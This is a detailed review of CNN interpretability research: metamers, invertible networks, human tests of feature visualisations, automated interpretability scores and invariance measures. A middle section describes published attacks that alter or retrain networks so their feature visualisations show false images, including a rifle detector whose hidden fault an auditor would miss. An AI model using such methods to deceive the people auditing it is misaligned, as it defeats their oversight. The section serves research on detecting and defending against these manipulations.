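About twenty people in each experiment then sorted the photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photograph, and people could name them. Recognition fell at later stages and came close to chance at the last ones, while the networks still classified the images correctly. All ten standard networks in the first two experiments showed this decline. People's mistakes on late-stage metamers had no reliable pattern, and many of the images resembled noise.

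Feather and colleagues got similar results from networks trained without labels and from networks trained to rely less on texture. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness prior to the search made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. The two kinds of study are therefore compatible, since a search with a prior finds the more natural images that share a code, while a search without one shows how unnatural the others can be.

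Other networks usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across many networks and stages, people could name largely the same metamers as other networks could. Much of the invariance therefore seems specific to the individual network, like the equivalence of a spike and a flat signal in the small example. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this with a procedure that matches one image to several networks, switching between them every few steps. The resulting late-layer metamers could look natural and recognisable, unlike those from single networks.

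Adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. Each training step finds the small change to an image that most disturbs the classification, then trains the network to give the altered image its correct label. People recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks significantly more often in every comparison, and other networks did too. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. Late-stage metamers were still less recognisable than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31), so robustness itself does not seem to be the cause. Changing AlexNet to reduce aliasing also made its metamers more recognisable, mainly at the middle stages.

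Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the search does not sample the set evenly. Near-chance recognition shows that the set contains unrecognisable images and that a search from noise readily finds them, but not what proportion of the set they make up or whether a camera would ever produce one.

### Networks that keep everything

All these results might suggest that a network classifies well because it throws away irrelevant detail. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a counterexample, a CNN from which one can recover the image exactly at any layer before the final averaging and class scores. Each block splits its input into two halves, x and x̃, and computes

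new x = x̃,  new x̃ = x + F(x̃),

where F consists of ordinary convolutions and ReLUs. If x = 5, x̃ = 3 and F(3) = 2, the output is (3, 7). To go back, one reads off x̃ = 3, computes F(3) again and subtracts it from 7 to get 5. This works even if F itself has no inverse. In place of strides and pooling, the network moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which makes the maps smaller without dropping any values.

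One version had a top-1 error of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-50, but it needed 181 million parameters, compared with the ResNet-50's 26 million. A second version with 29 million parameters had an error of 26.7%. Its reconstructions of the ImageNet validation photographs differed from the originals by about three parts in a million, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. A network therefore does not need to discard information internally to classify images well, although ordinary CNNs may still do so.

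The i-RevNet shrinks differences without erasing them. For small changes to a typical photograph, 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 directions accounted for 80% of the network's response, and 10,000 accounted for 97%. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that simple classifiers became steadily more accurate at deeper layers, much as they do in a ResNet. A detail shrunk a thousandfold hardly affects the distance between two codes. A search like Mahendran and Vedaldi's could therefore easily miss it, so a failed reconstruction is weak evidence that information is missing.

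A successful reconstruction proves that the information is present in the activations, provided the prior or the decoder could not have supplied it. It does not prove that the network uses the information, since an i-RevNet keeps every pixel, relevant or not. To find out what a network uses, one has to change something and observe the output. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested both presence and use with a photograph of a red apple that they recoloured green and blue. Their decoder recovered the colour from the class scores, so the colour information was present, and the network's predictions for the three versions showed that colour can strongly affect classification. They then set the five largest class scores to zero and decoded the rest. The reconstructed image depended much less on those five scores than on the other 995, which play no part in the network's top five guesses.

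## Testing whether visualisations are reliable and help people predict a network

A picture of what a unit responds to should help a person predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. For more than ten years after activation maximisation appeared, researchers judged its pictures mainly by how they looked. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure whether the pictures help people predict activations inside a CNN.

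### Choosing between two photographs

Their experiment uses a forced choice between two options, so guessing is right half the time. For one feature map of GoogLeNet, the participant sees nine reference images that excite the map strongly and nine that excite it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from the top of the map's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant picks the one they think excites the map more, rates their confidence and then learns the answer. The references are either real photographs or pictures generated with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues.

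Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline, but the ten participants did better with them and were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people varied how many references they saw. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors.

| References | Photographs | Generated pictures |
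|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (10 people) | 92 ± 2 | 82 ± 4 |
| Nine strong and nine weak (23 people) | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 4 |
| One strong only (23 people) | 73 ± 4 | 64 ± 5 |

People who knew CNNs well did no better than lay people. Feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret gave slightly better results than random ones. The difference was not significant, but a test on ten people could easily miss a small effect.

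Photographs have an obvious advantage as references because participants have to match them with other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how units behave on natural images. That is a fair standard for usefulness, but it does not explain why the generated pictures did worse. They may show the right feature in a form that people find hard to recognise in a photograph.

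### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Supporters claim that generated pictures isolate what causes a unit to respond. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a set of dog photographs cannot show whether the unit responds to the eye or the face. A generated picture might contain only an eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit's response.

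They took a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet unit and tried a 90-pixel square in every position. They kept two copies, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one with the square where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Of the 323 crowd workers, 50 took part in each of five conditions, which differed in the references:

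| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

All the references helped a little, and the generated pictures had no significant advantage over the others. People could do better than chance without references because some squares are plainly more damaging than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied patch. The references added only about four percentage points to what either rule could achieve. Carelessness is unlikely to explain these results, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

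However, the questions were not equally fair. The difference between the two squares' effects on the unit varied widely, and accuracy tended to rise with that difference, so some errors probably came from questions where the two effects were nearly equal. A 90-pixel square may also cover both an eye and much of the face around it. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether generated pictures show which of these a unit responds to, as they are supposed to.

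### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reused the original forced choice to test whether units are easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 crowd workers took part.

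With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. Generated pictures consistently helped less than photographs. They helped much more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with the standard one, but still far less than photographs. Generated pictures may have been at a disadvantage because researchers had developed the generation method mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of optimisation steps and how strongly the method favoured diverse images for each network, but could not revisit every other choice.

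The figure of 80% comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs lie at the extreme ends of the unit's range. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers kept the same references but used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell steeply with natural references and almost to chance with generated ones. With natural references, it fell further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so people had learned to recognise only the most extreme cases.

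If a unit had several triggers, the references might show one and the harder photographs another, which would make the harder task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against the units having several triggers because their activations formed a single smooth peak. But a unit that responds to both cats and cars would also produce a single peak if the two ranges of activation overlapped.

Even in the easy version, people may succeed without knowing what excites a unit. If the weak references include maize, a participant can reject a photograph of maize and choose the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the strong references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50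 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Those scores are 23 and 26 points above the new baselines, so the transformer ranks higher when the baselines are subtracted.

Borowski and colleagues found that photographs had the same advantage over generated pictures when people saw a single strong reference and no weak ones, so elimination cannot explain that advantage.

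### An automated substitute for the participants

Human tests are too expensive for whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that judging the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tested a measure of how similar two images look as a substitute for human judges. The measure's results agreed fairly well with people's choices for the early layers of ResNet-50.

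Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this into the Machine Interpretability Score. They used DreamSim, a similarity measure trained to match human judgements. Let E⁺ be the strong references, E⁻ the weak ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a photograph q and a set E. For each of the two photographs in a question, the program computes

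Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

If q⁺ is the photograph that really excites the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and α is a constant that sets how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 questions.

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.25 and 0.35. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.2, Δ(q⁻) is −0.1, and the difference is 0.3. With α = 1/0.16, p is 0.87. (The paper gives α as 0.16. Since DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, that value would keep p below about 0.66, whereas the paper reports scores of 0.99. The researchers presumably divided by 0.16.)

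They set α using 5% of the units from the 2023 study. Across all the units in that study, the score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the ceiling of 0.82 that they estimated from the limited number of human answers. For network averages, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers also tested predictions made in advance. Among the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

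Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Wider layers tended to have higher scores. While a ResNet-50 was training, its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

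The score measures how visibly the photographs that most activate a unit differ from those that least activate it. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A unit can therefore score highly while contributing little to recognition. The formula also subtracts similarity to the weak references, so the same process of elimination that Colin and colleagues found in people can raise a unit's score.

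### Networks altered to produce false pictures

The human experiments used unmodified networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified networks so that the pictures generated from them showed something unrelated to how the networks classified photographs.

One of their methods adds a small circuit. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers train a detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for any image that arises during activation maximisation, from the starting noise to the finished picture. They then build a new unit A from two intermediate ones:

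B = ReLU(D − kE),  C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),  A = B + C,

where k is a large constant, such as 1,000. For a photograph of a feather with D = 2, F = 9 and E = 1, B is zero and C is 9, so A outputs 9, just as F would. For an image that starts as noise, E is 0. C is then zero and A equals D, so the gradient comes from the doughnut unit and the search produces a doughnut. The researchers could also replace D with a filter containing a fixed pattern, which made a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa.

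They added such circuits to every class unit of GoogLeNet. The detector was right 99.49% of the time, so top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Another method needs no detector because it relies on the fact that generated images usually excite a unit much more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added a component to each unit in a layer of ResNet-50 that stayed at zero for photographs and switched on only at higher activations. The generated images for all 512 units were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

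An inspector could discover these additions by examining the architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided that by retraining the existing weights. Their attack relies on knowing roughly where the search begins. Let q be the numbers that the search adjusts, either pixels or wave components, and let t be their values for a target image. In the region between the usual starting noise and the target, the retraining makes the unit's activation approximate

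C − (γ/2)‖t − q‖²,

where C and γ are constants. Its gradient, γ(t − q), always points towards the target. A step of size ε therefore changes q to (1 − εγ)q + εγt. If εγ is 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and about 12% is left after 20 steps. A second term in the training objective keeps the network's activations on real photographs close to their original values.

The proof that this reaches the target covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked to some extent against Fourier optimisation with random image transformations. In one test, Bareeva and colleagues made ResNet-50's "wolf spider" picture resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The result had the dog's eyes and spotted fur and the ball's green colour, but not the target's layout. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Stronger manipulation brought the picture slightly closer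 to the target by one measure, but reduced accuracy to 71.5%. In small networks trained on simple images, the copy of the target was almost perfect.

The researchers also built a weapon detector on a vision transformer and trained it to label assault rifles as harmless. After the attack, the picture generated for its rifle feature showed a penguin, although the feature still distinguished rifles from other images perfectly. An auditor who looked only at generated pictures would have missed the fault.

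As a defence, they propose looking at the photographs that activate the feature most strongly. The rifle feature's top 100 contained no penguins. For the wolf spider unit, a Dalmatian ranked first, but the other leading photographs still suggested that the unit detects spiders. However, Bareeva and colleagues note that retraining can also change which photographs rank highest, as Nanfack and colleagues had shown. An attacker might combine the two manipulations. Starting the search from blurred photographs, as Nguyen and colleagues do, might also take it outside the region that the attack has reshaped, although an attacker who expected this could reshape the region around those starting points too.

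All these attacks require access to the weights. They are a serious problem for a regulator checking a company's network, but much less of one for researchers studying a network they trained themselves.

### Whether generated images take the same path as photographs

Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They used its class units because the correct meaning of each is known. At every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and the generated picture of its class. They rescaled the results so that different classes scored 0 and the same class scored 1. For example, if the correlations at one layer were 0.5 for the same class, 0.3 for different classes and 0.32 for the generated picture, the generated picture would score (0.32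 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

The generated pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a generated picture of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat about as much as a photograph of a pizza did. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A generated picture usually lacks an ordinary background and may repeat the object several times, which would lower the correlation even if the picture showed exactly the features that matter. People also could not have reached 82% in the first forced-choice experiment if the pictures were unrelated to how units respond to photographs. The low scores in the middle layers are still a problem, because units there respond to textures and parts of objects. If a generated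 cat does not activate the units that real cats activate, it is poor evidence of which parts the network uses to recognise cats.

### What a unit's extremes can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a viewer could infer from a generated picture under ideal conditions. They assumed that the search finds the true maximum and minimum, and that the viewer knows the activation at both. The viewer then has to predict the activation f(x) for any other image x.

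A viewer who predicts the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activations, f_min and f_max, can never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The researchers prove that no other way of using the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same two extremes that behaves so differently in between that the viewer must predict at least one of them badly.

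For example, suppose a unit has a single input between 0 and 1, and its activation goes from 0 at input 0 to 1 at input 1 without ever falling. The activation might stay near 0 until the input is almost 1, or rise to nearly 1 when the input is just above 0. At an input of 0.5, it would be almost 0 in the first case and almost 1 in the second, so a viewer who sees only the extremes cannot tell which one it is closer to.

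The result holds for neural networks, including those trained in the usual way to minimise error, and for piecewise linear functions such as ReLU networks. Reliable prediction is possible for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. If the viewer knows a strict enough limit on how fast the activation can change, they can at least tell which extreme a new image is closer to.

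These are worst-case results over all possible inputs. Trained units may behave far more regularly on photographs, and people's success in the easy forced choice suggests that many do. But accuracy falls steeply when the photographs are slightly less extreme, which shows that the problem also arises in practice. It affects photographs as well as generated pictures, since the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly also show only the top of its range.

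### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Generated pictures can reveal responses that are missing from the photographs that activate a channel most strongly, such as the response to flowers in Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel. Geirhos and colleagues consider the pictures useful for exploration but advise against using them to confirm an explanation. A separate test is still needed when both kinds of image are shown together. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, people who saw five photographs and four generated pictures did no better than people who saw only one kind.

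Newer generators may help more. The three forced-choice studies all used the approach of Olah and colleagues. VITAL instead matches the activation statistics of real images, so those results may not apply to it, and its pictures would probably do better on the comparison of paths through the network. But people in the study by Görgün and colleagues only rated and described images, without predicting activations, and a picture can be easy to recognise and still give a wrong idea of what excites the unit.

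Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that avoid the forced choice. In the first, participants see a picture generated with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heat maps showing where the feature is active in those photographs. They then click where they expect the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the second, they describe the feature in words. The study used sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed responses from 377 people.

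On a scale where 50 corresponds to clicking on a spot of average activity, the networks scored from 71 to 86. Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher, although the 2023 study had found no reliable link like this among individual units. Because every participant saw all three kinds of evidence, the scores do not measure how much the generated picture contributed. Participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Yet DINOv2 scored lowest on the clicking task, and participants' descriptions of its features agreed least.

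## Measuring how activations change when an image is moved, turned, resized or relit

Transformation analysis does not require interpreting a picture, but the experimenter has to choose how to measure the change in activations, and different measures can make the same network look quite different.

### Distance curves for five photographs

Zeiler and Fergus tested five photographs by shifting each one vertically, resizing it or rotating it by growing amounts. They used the simplest measure of change, the Euclidean distance between the new feature vector and the original one, and calculated it in the first layer and in the seventh, which is fully connected. They also recorded the probability of the true label.

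Small transformations greatly changed the activations in the first layer. The effect was smaller in layer 7, where the change in activations grew nearly in proportion to the size of the shift or scaling. The network's output was stable under shifts and scalings but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry, such as an entertainment centre.

The distance in layer 1 can jump even if the layer loses nothing when the image moves. In the example from the first section, a one-pixel shift turns the response [0,6,3,0,0] into [0,0,6,3,0]. The distance between them is about 7.3, more than the length of the original vector (6.7). A two-pixel shift gives [0,0,0,6,3] and a distance of 9.5. In a longer signal, every larger shift would also give 9.5, because the old and new responses no longer overlap. The curve therefore rises steeply and then goes flat, although the layer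 is perfectly equivariant and its maximum never changes. A distance curve can show that a layer isn't invariant, but not whether its response changes in an orderly way.

Raw distance has other weaknesses. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but doubles every distance in the earlier layer. Dividing by the length of the feature vector fixes this but can make a large change look small. If a unit's activation lies between 100 and 102 for all photographs, a change of 1 is about 1% of the activation but half of the unit's range. Correlation, which subtracts the mean first, is less affected. A dead unit, which outputs zero for every image, has a raw distance of zero and so looks perfectly invariant.

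### Firing rates

A better score has to reward a unit for ignoring the transformation and penalise it for ignoring everything. The threshold test described in the first section, which comes from *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009), does this. Goodfellow and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that the unit exceeds it, or "fires", on about 1% of random inputs. The score is

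S = L / G,

where L is the firing rate on transformed copies of the unit's favourite inputs (those that excite it most) and G is the rate on random inputs. A unit that fires on 60% of the transformed favourites and 1% of random inputs scores 60. One that always fires scores 1, and the highest possible score is about 100.

The test used a striped pattern, which a computer can shift or rotate exactly, and natural video at 60 frames per second. For the video, the "transformed" inputs were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. Video made it possible to test rotation in depth, but the changes were small because they covered only a twelfth of a second in each direction.

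Goodfellow and colleagues applied the test to networks trained without labels, three years before AlexNet. One type, the convolutional deep belief network, resembles a CNN in sharing weights across positions and pooling neighbouring responses. Its scores rose from the first layer to the second:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Stripes, rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 |
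| Video, shift | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The striped and video rows can't be compared because each test has its own random inputs. Some of the rise may also come from the larger receptive field in layer 2, which is 31 pixels wide instead of 11, so a moving object takes longer to leave it.

Stacked autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild their input and have no built-in pooling, gained much less invariance from depth. Their deeper layers were slightly less invariant to shifts but more invariant to rotation. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that stacking layers is not enough by itself.

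To compare autoencoder depths, they averaged the scores of only the best-scoring 20% of units. A network might reasonably use one group of units for an object's identity and another for its orientation, and an average over all units would penalise it for the second group. The 20% cutoff is arbitrary, though, and a layer can score highly even if its activations as a whole change a great deal.

### Variance over transformations and over images

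Quiroga and colleagues, in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, do without the threshold. They arrange a unit's activations in a table with one row per image and one column per transformation. The variance along a row comes from the transformation, and the variance down a column comes from the differences between images. Their score is the ratio of the two averages:

NV = (mean variance of the rows) / (mean variance of the columns).

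Here is a small table for one unit:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Photograph B | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Photograph C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The entries in each row deviate from the row's mean by −1, 0 and 1. Their squares add up to 2, and dividing by one less than the number of entries gives a variance of 1. The entries in each column deviate by 3, 0 and −3, so the variance is 18/2 = 9. The ratio is 1/9, or about 0.11, so the unit is close to invariant. Swapping the rows and columns gives a ratio of 9, for a unit whose activation depends mostly on the angle and little on the photograph. Multiplying every activation by ten changes neither ratio, so the measure doesn't depend on the scale of the activations.

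A ratio of 0 means exact invariance, and a ratio of 1 means that transforming an image changes the activation as much as switching to another image does. Dead units would give 0/0, so Quiroga and colleagues assign them a ratio of 1. The ratio is infinite for units with zero column variance but positive row variance. This happens at the edges of feature maps when every training image has a black border and the transformation moves something into it.

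The score depends on the images chosen. If the photographs are very similar, the columns' variance shrinks and the same unit looks less invariant. For a feature map, the method averages the variances over all positions before dividing, so it compares each position with itself. A map that shifts along with the image therefore counts as changing, as it does with raw distance.

Quiroga and colleagues tested the score on small CNNs trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training on wider ranges of rotation, scaling or shift increased the measured invariance, mostly in the fully connected layers and only occasionally in the last convolutional ones. Thirty copies trained from different random weights had almost the same average score at each layer. The pattern changed with the dataset and the transformation, however, so a single invariance figure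 for a CNN would mean little.

They also report that the firing-rate score often showed *less* invariance after training on transformed images. This may not be a fair test of the older score. To save memory, they estimated the threshold from a normal distribution instead of finding the true top 1%. Their printed formula also averages the local firing rate over the whole dataset, while Goodfellow and colleagues used only the inputs that excite the unit most.

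### Thresholds in AlexNet and ResNet

The effect on the final label is easier to interpret than any of these scores, but it provides little information about the layers in between. In *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bunne and colleagues gradually increased the strength of nine transformations to find when AlexNet or a ResNet changed its prediction. Four were geometric (shift, rotation, stretching and zoom), and the others were brightness, contrast, fading to greyscale, blur and noise.

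Both networks tolerated each transformation up to a threshold that depended on the transformation and the class. Rotation sharply reduced the probability of most classes but left that of an orange unchanged. For objects with an axis of symmetry, the probability recovered at 180°. These cases are not evidence that the network is invariant to rotation, because the symmetry is in the object. The same is true of Zeiler and Fergus's entertainment centre.

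Bunne and colleagues then trained a small module to find the largest changes of position and colour that AlexNet would tolerate. The module learned to zoom out but never to zoom in strongly, and it never rotated an image by more than a few degrees. It learned only slight colour changes, even after the researchers gave colour extra weight in the objective. They suggest that CNNs may be very sensitive to colour. However, the module could also have learned colour changes slowly because of a quirk of the optimisation, so this result needs support from direct measurements of the layers.

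### Rendered objects

Photographs rarely let an experimenter change only the lighting or only the colour of an object. In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) instead rendered images from almost 2,900 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. They varied one factor at a time along with the choice of model, which they call style. The factors included 36 viewing angles, 36 positions, 40 sizes, 36 light positions and 125 colours.

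For each combination they recorded the features in the last three layers before the class scores: the final pooling layer (pool5) and two fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7). They then split each feature vector, measured from the overall mean, into a part that depends only on the style, a part that depends only on the other factor, and a residual:

F(style, factor) = F₁(style) + F₂(factor) + Δ.

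The three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance. Suppose a feature's value is 0 for one chair seen from the left and 2 from the right, and 4 and 10 for a second chair. The overall mean is 4. The chairs' means are 1 and 7, which gives style a variance of 9. The views' means are 2 and 6, which gives viewpoint a variance of 4. The total variance is 14, which leaves 1 for the residual, because turning the second chair changes the feature more than turning the first.

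Aubry and Russell studied AlexNet, a network with the same architecture trained to recognise scenes (Places), and an eight-layer network from Oxford (VGG CNN-S). The table gives the percentage of variance that each factor explains by itself, averaged over the five kinds of object. "Viewpoint" combines the experiments on angle, position and size.

| Factor | Network | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
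| Viewpoint | AlexNet | 26.4 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| | VGG CNN-S | 21.2 | 16.4 | 12.3 |
| | Places | 26.8 | 21.4 | 17.8 |
| Object colour | AlexNet | 23.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| | VGG CNN-S | 15.0 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| | Places | 23.4 | 29.4 | 34.9 |
| Background colour | AlexNet | 17.3 | 16.2 | 14.4 |
| | VGG CNN-S | 9.1 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| | Places | 24.3 | 29.6 | 35.1 |

In all three networks, the influence of viewpoint decreases from layer to layer while that of style increases. In AlexNet, the share of style rises from 28.2% to 49.4%. The fc6 features were also largely the same whether an object faced left or right.

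A test on real photographs supports this. Aubry and Russell matched 1,000 photographs of chairs to the rendered views with the most similar AlexNet features and compared the orientations. The orientations agreed to within 20 degrees for 60% of the photographs with pool5 features, 39% with fc6 and 26% with fc7. In ETH-80, a collection of real objects photographed from 41 directions, the share of rotation fell only from 35.4% to 29.5%, so the decline may be smaller outside rendered images.

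### Colour does not fade with depth

The influence of an object's colour stays level with depth in AlexNet and grows in the other two networks, so the upper layers do not become more tolerant of colour as they do of viewpoint. Aubry and Russell suggest that the networks keep the information that helps with their tasks. Colour is a stronger clue to a type of scene than to a type of object, and an object's own colour is a better clue to what it is than the background colour. In the Places network, which classifies whole scenes, object and background colour have about equal influence by fc7.

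For a plain coloured square on a coloured background, however, the background explained about twice as much of the variance in AlexNet's fc7 as the square did (39.9% against 19.2%). The preference for the object's colour therefore seems to depend on the object being recognisable, although the relative areas of object and background may also matter.

The percentages also depend on what else varies, so the trend across layers is more informative than any single percentage. The *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667*, which accompanies the paper, lists each kind of object separately. Colour explains 51.0% of AlexNet's fc7 variance for cars but only 13.2% for chairs. Chairs differ far more in shape than cars do, so style accounts for most of the variance and leaves less for colour.

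### How much the direction of the light matters

The lighting results appear only in the *Supplementary material*. For the two sets of objects covered, the position of the light explains between 0.1% and 1.7% of the variance in every network and layer. Aubry and Russell conclude that the networks are largely independent of lighting.

This understates the effect of the light, because those percentages count only what the light does to all objects alike. Light from the left brightens different surfaces on different models, and any such effect goes into the residual. To find the total effect of the light, one can subtract the share of style from 100%. What remains is the average variation within a single object as the light moves, which is essentially the numerator of Quiroga and colleagues' ratio. The same calculation works for the other factors. In AlexNet it gives:

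| What varies | Within-object share, pool5 | Within-object share, fc7 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 72% | 51% |
| Object colour | 43% | 48% |
| Light position, first set | 23% | 25% |
| Light position, second set | 7% | 6% |

Moving the light still has the weakest effect, but in the first set it accounts for a quarter of the variance. The effect hardly changes between pool5 and fc7, so these layers do not seem to add any tolerance to lighting. Any tolerance must come from earlier layers or from the limited range of the stimuli. The renderer used matte surfaces and moved a single light, which is a much smaller change than from noon to dusk.

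### Units that respond to colour

Aubry and Russell's percentages describe whole layers. To find out how many individual units depend on colour, researchers compare a unit's responses to its favourite image patches with its responses to grey copies of them. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) gives the index as

α = 1 − Σw′ⱼ / Σwⱼ,

where wⱼ is the unit's activation for patch j in colour and w′ⱼ its activation for the same patch in grey. If the activations average 0.8 in colour and 0.5 in grey, α is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. By that paper's cut-offs, a unit above 0.25 is highly colour-selective and a unit below 0.1 is practically colour-blind.

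*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) applied a colour-selectivity index to every convolutional layer of a trained network. About 40% of the units in the first layer were colour-selective, compared with 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper ones. Most deep units therefore respond to the image patches that activate them most, with or without colour.

The falling proportion of colour-selective units can be reconciled with the steady or rising influence of colour in Aubry and Russell's experiment. Their measurements begin at the final pooling layer, after most of the fall has occurred. The two studies also measure different things. A fifth of the units can account for much of a layer's variance if their responses change strongly. Painting a car red may also excite units that are not colour-selective, because it changes the contrast between the car and its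 background.

Like the galleries of top photographs, the index is based only on the patches that excite a unit most. A unit that responds most strongly to a grey pattern but also moderately to anything orange would therefore be classed as insensitive to colour. The index also doesn't distinguish a unit that responds only to red from one that responds to any strong colour.

Training data seems to affect the proportion of colour-selective units. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) calculated the index for the convolutional image encoder of CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, using the 100 ImageNet patches that activated each unit most strongly. It found somewhat fewer colour-selective units than is usual in networks trained to recognise objects. The paper suggests that some units switched from responding to colour to responding to pattern as CLIP learned to read text in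 images. This is consistent with the result, but the two kinds of network differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that reading is the cause.

### Two meanings of lower contrast

Contrast experiments depend on the formula that lowers the contrast. Let 0 be black and 1 white, and take two neighbouring pixels of 0.2 and 0.8. Bunne and colleagues multiply all values by a constant, so at one half the pixels become 0.1 and 0.4. The difference between them is halved, but so is their average brightness. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, instead pull every pixel towards mid-grey:

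I_c = (c/100) I + (1 − c/100)/2.

At c = 50 the pixels become 0.35 and 0.65, and their average stays at 0.5. Michelson contrast, a standard measure, is the difference between the lightest and darkest values divided by their sum. By this measure, the second method lowers the contrast from 0.6 to 0.3, while the first leaves it at 0.6 and only darkens the picture. The two studies' results for "contrast" therefore describe the effects of different changes.

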